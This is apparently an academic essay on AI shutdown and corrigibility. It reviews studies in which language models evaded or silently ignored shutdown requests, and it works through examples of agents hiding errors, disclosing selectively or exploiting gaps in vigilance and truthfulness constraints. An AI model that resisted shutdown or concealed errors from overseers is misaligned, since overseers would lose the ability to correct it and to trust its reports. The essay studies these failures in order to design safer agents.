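Thornley agrees that an agent that valued resisting shutdown for its own sake would be a serious problem, and he thinks training might plausibly produce one if it never taught the agent anything about shutdown. But he expects training for POST and Neutrality+ to prevent this. He compares the problem to a model that is taught to behave badly whenever it sees the year 2024 and might also start behaving badly when it sees 2023. Trainers can stop this by rewarding good behaviour in response to 2023.

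Cullen and colleagues' results support him a little, since training the models on choices between lengths also made them less willing to give something up to delay shutdown. But the training didn't reward the models for overcoming obstacles, so it didn't test whether learning to do that would conflict with what they learned from the choices between lengths.

Thornley's comparison is also less reassuring about inspections than about shutdown, because DReST teaches an agent how to treat different run lengths but not how to treat an overseer who asks for extra tests and then lets the work continue. An agent that has learned to get around obstacles may treat that overseer as one.

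### How ordinary models respond to shutdown

Experiments on language models without this training show how hard it is to infer an agent's motives from its behaviour. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some of the most capable models often got around the shutdown. Clearer instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not always eliminate it. Other researchers eliminated it in three models by explaining how to comply.

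The models may therefore have been following an instruction to finish the problems rather than avoiding shutdown for its own sake. Thorstad adds that this was a single study of a harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model.

*ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, addresses some of this ambiguity by letting models check whether a request to stop comes from an authorised person. The researchers inserted such requests into recorded work sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Its rate on those tasks was 47.5% in a smaller set of runs where it could not check requests.

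In the developer conversations, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so uncertainty about who sent the request doesn't explain every refusal. One model, Kimi K3, postponed a confirmed shutdown because its completed repair was still "unsubmitted". Across the three settings, 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses explicitly put the task ahead of stopping. These are the models' stated reasons, as labelled by another model, and may not have caused the behaviour.

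Many models that didn't comply with shutdown also didn't say so. On the software and command-line tasks, most of them issued the next command without using the options to refuse or postpone shutdown. An overseer who counted only explicit refusals would therefore miss most of the non-compliance. But the overseer in these tests has already decided to stop the agent, so the tests don't measure whether a model would have disclosed a fault that might have led to that decision.

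### What a test of disclosure would need

To test this, researchers could plant a known error in an agent's earlier work and give the agent a chance to notice it. The overseer, a person or a program, would decide whether to stop the agent based partly on the agent's report. The researchers would also vary what happens when the overseer lets the work continue, as in the three versions of the reporting example.

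Comparing the same model before and after DReST training would then show whether the training affects its honesty. If neutrality works as the theory predicts, the trained model should report more errors than before when reports lead to help, but should still hide them when reports lead to burdensome checks. The instructions would have to make clear that the overseer wants to know about errors. Otherwise, the model might omit them only because it thought its job was to finish the task, which may also explain Schlatter and colleagues' results.

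Planted errors could also be useful in training. Cullen and colleagues repeat Thornley's argument that POST is comparatively easy to reward correctly because trainers can observe how long a run lasts. Trainers usually can't observe what an agent has left out of its report, but they can if they planted the error. An agent might still learn to report only the kinds of error that trainers plant, so the test would have to include kinds it had not seen in training.

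## Adding a separate requirement that the overseer be informed

Indifferent and neutral agents still hide an error when reporting it would lead to burdensome checks. One response is to add a separate condition about what the overseer knows or what the agent says. Carey and Everitt make this condition a constraint on the agent's actions, while Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes it an objective that outweighs the task.

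### Maximising reward within constraints

Carey and Everitt's algorithm takes a task reward, R, and picks the policy with the highest expected R among those that meet three constraints. The agent must be obedient (it shuts down on request), leave the overseer vigilant (they request shutdown whenever their information implies that continuing is worse) and be cautious (shutting it down doesn't leave the overseer below a neutral level of utility). In symbols, the algorithm maximises E[R] subject to

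P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1, P(overseer is vigilant) = 1 and E[U | do(shutdown)] ≥ 0,

where U is what the overseer really wants. If any policy meets all three constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable policy. The proof is immediate, because the constraints are simply the definition of shutdown instructability.

This requirement stops the agent in Example 25 from manipulating its overseer for a small bonus, so the overseer gets 1/2 instead of −1/4. With a large enough bonus, the agent would still manipulate the overseer and then shut down regardless of what they asked for. The constraints allow this because the overseer gets 0 when the agent shuts down.

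To see how the constraints deal with hidden errors, suppose an agent takes on 120 jobs and makes an error in half of them. As before, a sound job is worth 1 to the overseer, a faulty job −3, and a stopped job 0. The agent earns 10 for each job it continues and nothing for the others.

If the agent always says "no errors", the jobs are worth −1 on average. Carey and Everitt calculate this average from the agent's actual policy, not from what the overseer believes about it. A trusting overseer who lets the jobs continue is therefore not vigilant, and the constraint rules out the lie. A sceptical overseer who knows the agent's record stops every job, so the constraint permits the lie but the agent gains nothing from it.

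Facing the sceptical overseer, the agent does better by reporting errors, though not all of them:

| Policy | Jobs that continue | Agent's reward | Overseer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all 60 errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report all 60 errors | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| Report 40 and hide 20 | 80 | 800 | 0 |

In the last row, the jobs without a reported error are worth 60 × 1 − 20 × 3 = 0, so vigilance doesn't require the overseer to stop them, and the table assumes that the overseer stops only the jobs they have to. The agent could follow this policy by never reporting errors in one of three equally common kinds of file. Unlike indifference, the constraint gives the agent a reason to inform the overseer, but the agent informs them only as much as it must. The overseer ends up no better off than if they had stopped everything, which is the least that Carey and Everitt's guarantee allows.

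The agent can also have an incentive to conceal errors that don't justify a shutdown. In the version of the reporting example with costly checks, suppose the overseer would dislike the error but would still be better off letting the work continue. Concealing the error then leaves the overseer vigilant, so the constraint has no effect. R is an ordinary reward with no compensation for a press, so concealment again gains the agent the ordinary maximiser's full 5.4, including the 5 from avoiding a press. Replacing R with a utility-indifferent objective would reduce this gain to 1.

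Carey and Everitt list other kinds of influence that their definition allows. The agent can influence the overseer's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything except shutdown, provided that letting the agent continue is still good on balance. It can even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant.

### Why the agent shouldn't just decide for itself

An agent that knew what its overseer wanted could shut down at the right times without keeping them informed. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment* and show that, combined with caution, it also leaves the overseer with an expected utility of at least 0. But in their chatbot example, one shutdown-aligned policy manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite. The user gets what they originally wanted, but has no control. If they came to care only about whether the chatbot obeyed them, this policy would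 give them a utility of −1, while an immediate shutdown would give them 0.

Carey and Everitt use Alexander Turner's test of control, called non-obstruction. An agent passes if people would do at least as well with it as with an immediate shutdown, even if they changed their minds about what they wanted. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes for every change of mind that doesn't itself make the overseer less vigilant.

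The proof also shows why vigilance has to be certain. If there is any chance that the overseer fails to request a needed shutdown, one can construct preferences under which that failure is arbitrarily bad. This is a very demanding standard for an overseer whose job is to read reports.

### Vigilance depends on what the overseer really wants

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that whether continuing is worse than shutdown depends on U, the overseer's true utility function, and that caution does too. This is the main difficulty, because designers who had U could build an agent that maximised it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

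Using an estimate of U doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate can have the same gaps as the task utility. A designer who overlooked the error when writing U_N will probably overlook it again when writing the estimate that defines vigilance. The agent can then hide the error and still meet the constraint as written.

Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approach vigilance without knowing U. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, or trainers could teach the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies. They also suggest using indifference methods to discourage lying. This would help with lies told to avoid a press, but not with lies told to avoid checks. They expect some existing methods to fall short of certain vigilance, and leave the question of when a method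 comes close enough to future work.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi's agent plays a version of the off-switch game, a standard model in which an assistant can let a person decide whether it should act. The assistant sends a message, which may be empty. It then either acts without permission, shuts itself off or waits for the person to approve the action or switch it off. Five objectives determine its choice. The weights below are an illustration that meets Nayebi's conditions when task utility stays between −12 and 12 and the smallest possible low-impact penalty is 0.1:

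| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or shutting itself off | 600 |
| Access to the switch | 0, minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 500 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 400 |
| Low impact | 0, minus the average change in a set of other measures | 300 |
| Task | The task utility | 1 |

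The agent maximises the weighted sum, which works like a ranking because the gaps between the weights are large and the task utility is bounded. A lie lowers the truthfulness score by 2, which reduces the sum by 800, and it could add back at most 300 from low impact and 24 from the task. Even the smallest low-impact penalty reduces the sum by 0.1 × 300 = 30, which is more than the 24 the task can add.

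Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy is to wait for approval, keep the switch working, say only true things, avoid any low-impact penalty and, within those limits, maximise the task utility. A second theorem allows for errors in learning the objectives and in planning. It shows that the chance of a failure is at most the total error times a constant that depends on the weights. For the weights above, the constant is about 0.18, so a total error of 0.1 keeps the chance of failure below 2%. Failure includes acting without permission, self-shutdown, lying and incurring a low-impact penalty, but not leaving out information.

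Nayebi also proves that the person benefits on average, but only by assuming that they are vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's algorithm, the agent must ensure that the person is vigilant. Nayebi's proof measures the benefit by the same task utility that the agent maximises, so the measured benefit leaves out any error that this utility leaves out.

A third theorem extends the results to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves. Its guarantee of net benefit is very weak as stated. The guarantee is vacuous unless the agent's expected task utility in its worst safe round is at least the maximum possible in any round. Even then, it guarantees a non-negative benefit only if there is no error.

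### Silence counts as truthful

In the reporting example, switching the agent off plays the role of a press. The agent waits for the overseer whatever it says about the error, and the switch keeps working, so the first two objectives make no difference. With costly checks, the other scores that matter are:

| What the agent says | Truthfulness | Expected task utility |
|---|---|---|
| It found no errors | −1 | 9 |
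| Nothing | 1 | 9 |
| It lists the nine checks that the work passed | 1 | 9 |
| It reports the error | 1 | 3.6 |

The ranking rules out the lie. But the truthfulness objective scores only the statements an agent makes, so silence and selective disclosure receive the maximum score. Both beat an honest report by 5.4 on Nayebi's task objective because that objective, like Carey and Everitt's R, doesn't compensate the agent for being switched off. The agent would stay silent even if the overseer would have helped, whereas a utility-indifferent agent would report the error.

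Nayebi writes that the low-impact objective blocks true statements that mislead people toward irreversible outcomes. It might do so when the outcome is irreversible, but it doesn't help in this example. The objective measures change against what would happen if the agent did nothing, and not mentioning the error is close to doing nothing.

It could even discourage reporting. One of Nayebi's suggested measures concerns the chance of a shutdown, and according to the accompanying text, the agent is penalized for raising or lowering this chance. Silence leaves it at 0.1, while a report raises it to 0.6. If this is one of five measures, the penalty for reporting the error is (0.5 / 5) × 300 = 30. However, the formula itself appears to measure whether anyone *could* shut the agent down, which doesn't depend on what the overseer thinks of the work. If so, the agent isn't penalized for either reporting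 the error or staying silent.

Designers could close part of this gap by making the agent answer specific questions, such as "Did the work fail any check?" A false answer would be a lie, and the overseer would at least see a blank. But the agent would then have a reason not to run checks that it might have to report. If a check would find an error half the time, the agent would lose 0.5 × 5.4 = 2.7 on average by running it and answering truthfully. Designers would therefore also have to ask which checks the agent skipped, and they can't ask about a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

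### Whether the agent would look for loopholes

Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception because an agent that still gains from the programmers' false beliefs will look for ways around the penalty's definition. They think something has already gone wrong once the agent starts looking, even if it is bound to fail, because the programmers have built a system that looks for ways to harm them. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

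A penalty can fail because the agent gains more from deception than the penalty takes away, or because the agent finds a kind of influence that the definition doesn't cover. For example, in the version with costly checks, a penalty of 3 wouldn't stop an ordinary maximiser from lying, since the lie gains it 5.4. Constraints and heavily weighted objectives prevent the first kind of failure, because no gain on the task is large enough to justify a violation.

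They don't prevent the other kind. Nayebi's agent doesn't even need an unusual method, because silence is the easiest thing it can do.

The objection applies less to vigilance, because Carey and Everitt define it by its result. If the overseer fails to request a needed shutdown, the agent has violated the constraint, whether it lied, stayed silent or used a trick nobody foresaw. But the agent still looks for any concealment the constraint allows, as it did when it hid 20 of its 60 errors. And designers who can't calculate vigilance exactly would have to use a substitute, such as a model that predicts when the overseer would want a shutdown. The agent would then gain by finding cases the model gets wrong, so the objection applies fully to the substitute.

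Soares and colleagues would prefer a system that never has an incentive to manipulate its overseer. Indifference comes closer to this, but only for the incentive to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. It is worth combining indifference with a requirement that the overseer be informed, because an agent that gains less from concealment has less reason to look for loopholes in that requirement.

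### Training honesty or training POST

The commenter who proposed the hidden successor argues that if trainers could teach an agent to follow Timestep Dominance in every situation, they could teach it honesty just as reliably, and that honesty would make it safe. Thornley's approach would then be worthwhile only if its principles were easier to teach than honesty.

Thornley claims that they are, for three reasons. Trainers can accurately reward the agent for following the principles, since they can see how long a run lasts. The principles are also simple, and training for them never gives the agent a chance to learn a goal that would make it worth pretending to be safe. He plans to begin this training at the start of reinforcement learning, when the agent is unlikely to be able to pretend. He thinks none of this is true of honesty.

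The commenter disagrees about simplicity, arguing that a rule can be short to write down and still be unnatural for the system that has to learn it. The commenter doubts that even selective breeding could instil POST in people. Honesty seems a more natural concept, and it is easy to reward if trainers use only clear cases and rely on the agent to generalise to harder ones. The commenter points out that Thornley relies on the same kind of generalisation, since Timestep Dominance depends on very unlikely situations that never occur in training.

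Thornley seems right that run lengths are easier to score than honesty. Cullen and colleagues' results with language models also suggest that what the models learn in training carries over to some new situations, but the tests used short written questions and included no comparison to models trained for honesty. The commenter's plan also has a weakness specific to concealment, because an agent trained on clear cases might learn to admit only the errors that a trainer could find.

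Honesty training would still be needed even if POST training worked perfectly, because a neutral agent still hides its error to avoid costly checks.

POST might make this requirement easier to train, though. Thornley considers training agents to repair a broken shutdown button. An ordinary money-making agent has two reasons to resist learning this: repairs take effort, and a working button makes an early shutdown more likely. A POST agent has only the first reason. Suppose a proper repair means connecting ten wires, but the agent can satisfy what it has learned by connecting nine. The ordinary agent has a strong reason to stop at nine, while the POST agent has none if both repairs take the same effort. Similarly, a POST agent has no reason to leave the most alarming error out of a report just because it might lead the overseer to press the button, but it may still leave out the error that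 would lead to the most checks.

### Agents that respect requests

Thornley's first theorem assumes that an agent cares about trying to manipulate its shutdown button only because of the consequences. Thorstad objects that this assumption stops being plausible once people can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do. He compares the agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it when told to.

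A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the danger may now prefer to shut down. This is compatible with Thornley's assumption, because the agent still cares only about consequences. But an agent that also cares about respecting people's wishes would violate the assumption, because it would prefer a history in which it honoured the request to one in which it tried to get around it, even if everything afterwards were the same.

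Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce such an aversion. He worries, among other things, that an agent might treat it as separate from its real goals, as some people treat an instinctive fear of heights, and try to overcome it. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people had urgently told it to stop. Thornley argues for the much weaker claim that agents won't always do what people want, which is also true of Thorstad's dog, though it wouldn't kill him.

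Thorstad's reply is somewhat persuasive about catastrophes, which are his subject. It is less persuasive about an agent that hides an ordinary error to save time, since an agent could care a good deal about people and still do that. Both changes he describes also begin when the overseer makes a request, which successful concealment prevents, so the agent gets no new evidence of danger and has no instruction to disobey.

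People could get around this by making a standing request before the work begins, for example that the agent report every error it finds. An agent that respected people's wishes would then have a reason to report an error before anyone suspected it. How strong that reason must be depends on what else the agent gains from silence. Suppose the agent values complying with the request at r units, whether or not a press follows. In the version with costly checks, an ordinary maximiser reports the error only if r is above 5.4, and a utility-indifferent agent only if r is above 1. For a neutral+ agent that gives both trajectory lengths equal weight, the threshold is 0.5, because the agent counts r once at each length.
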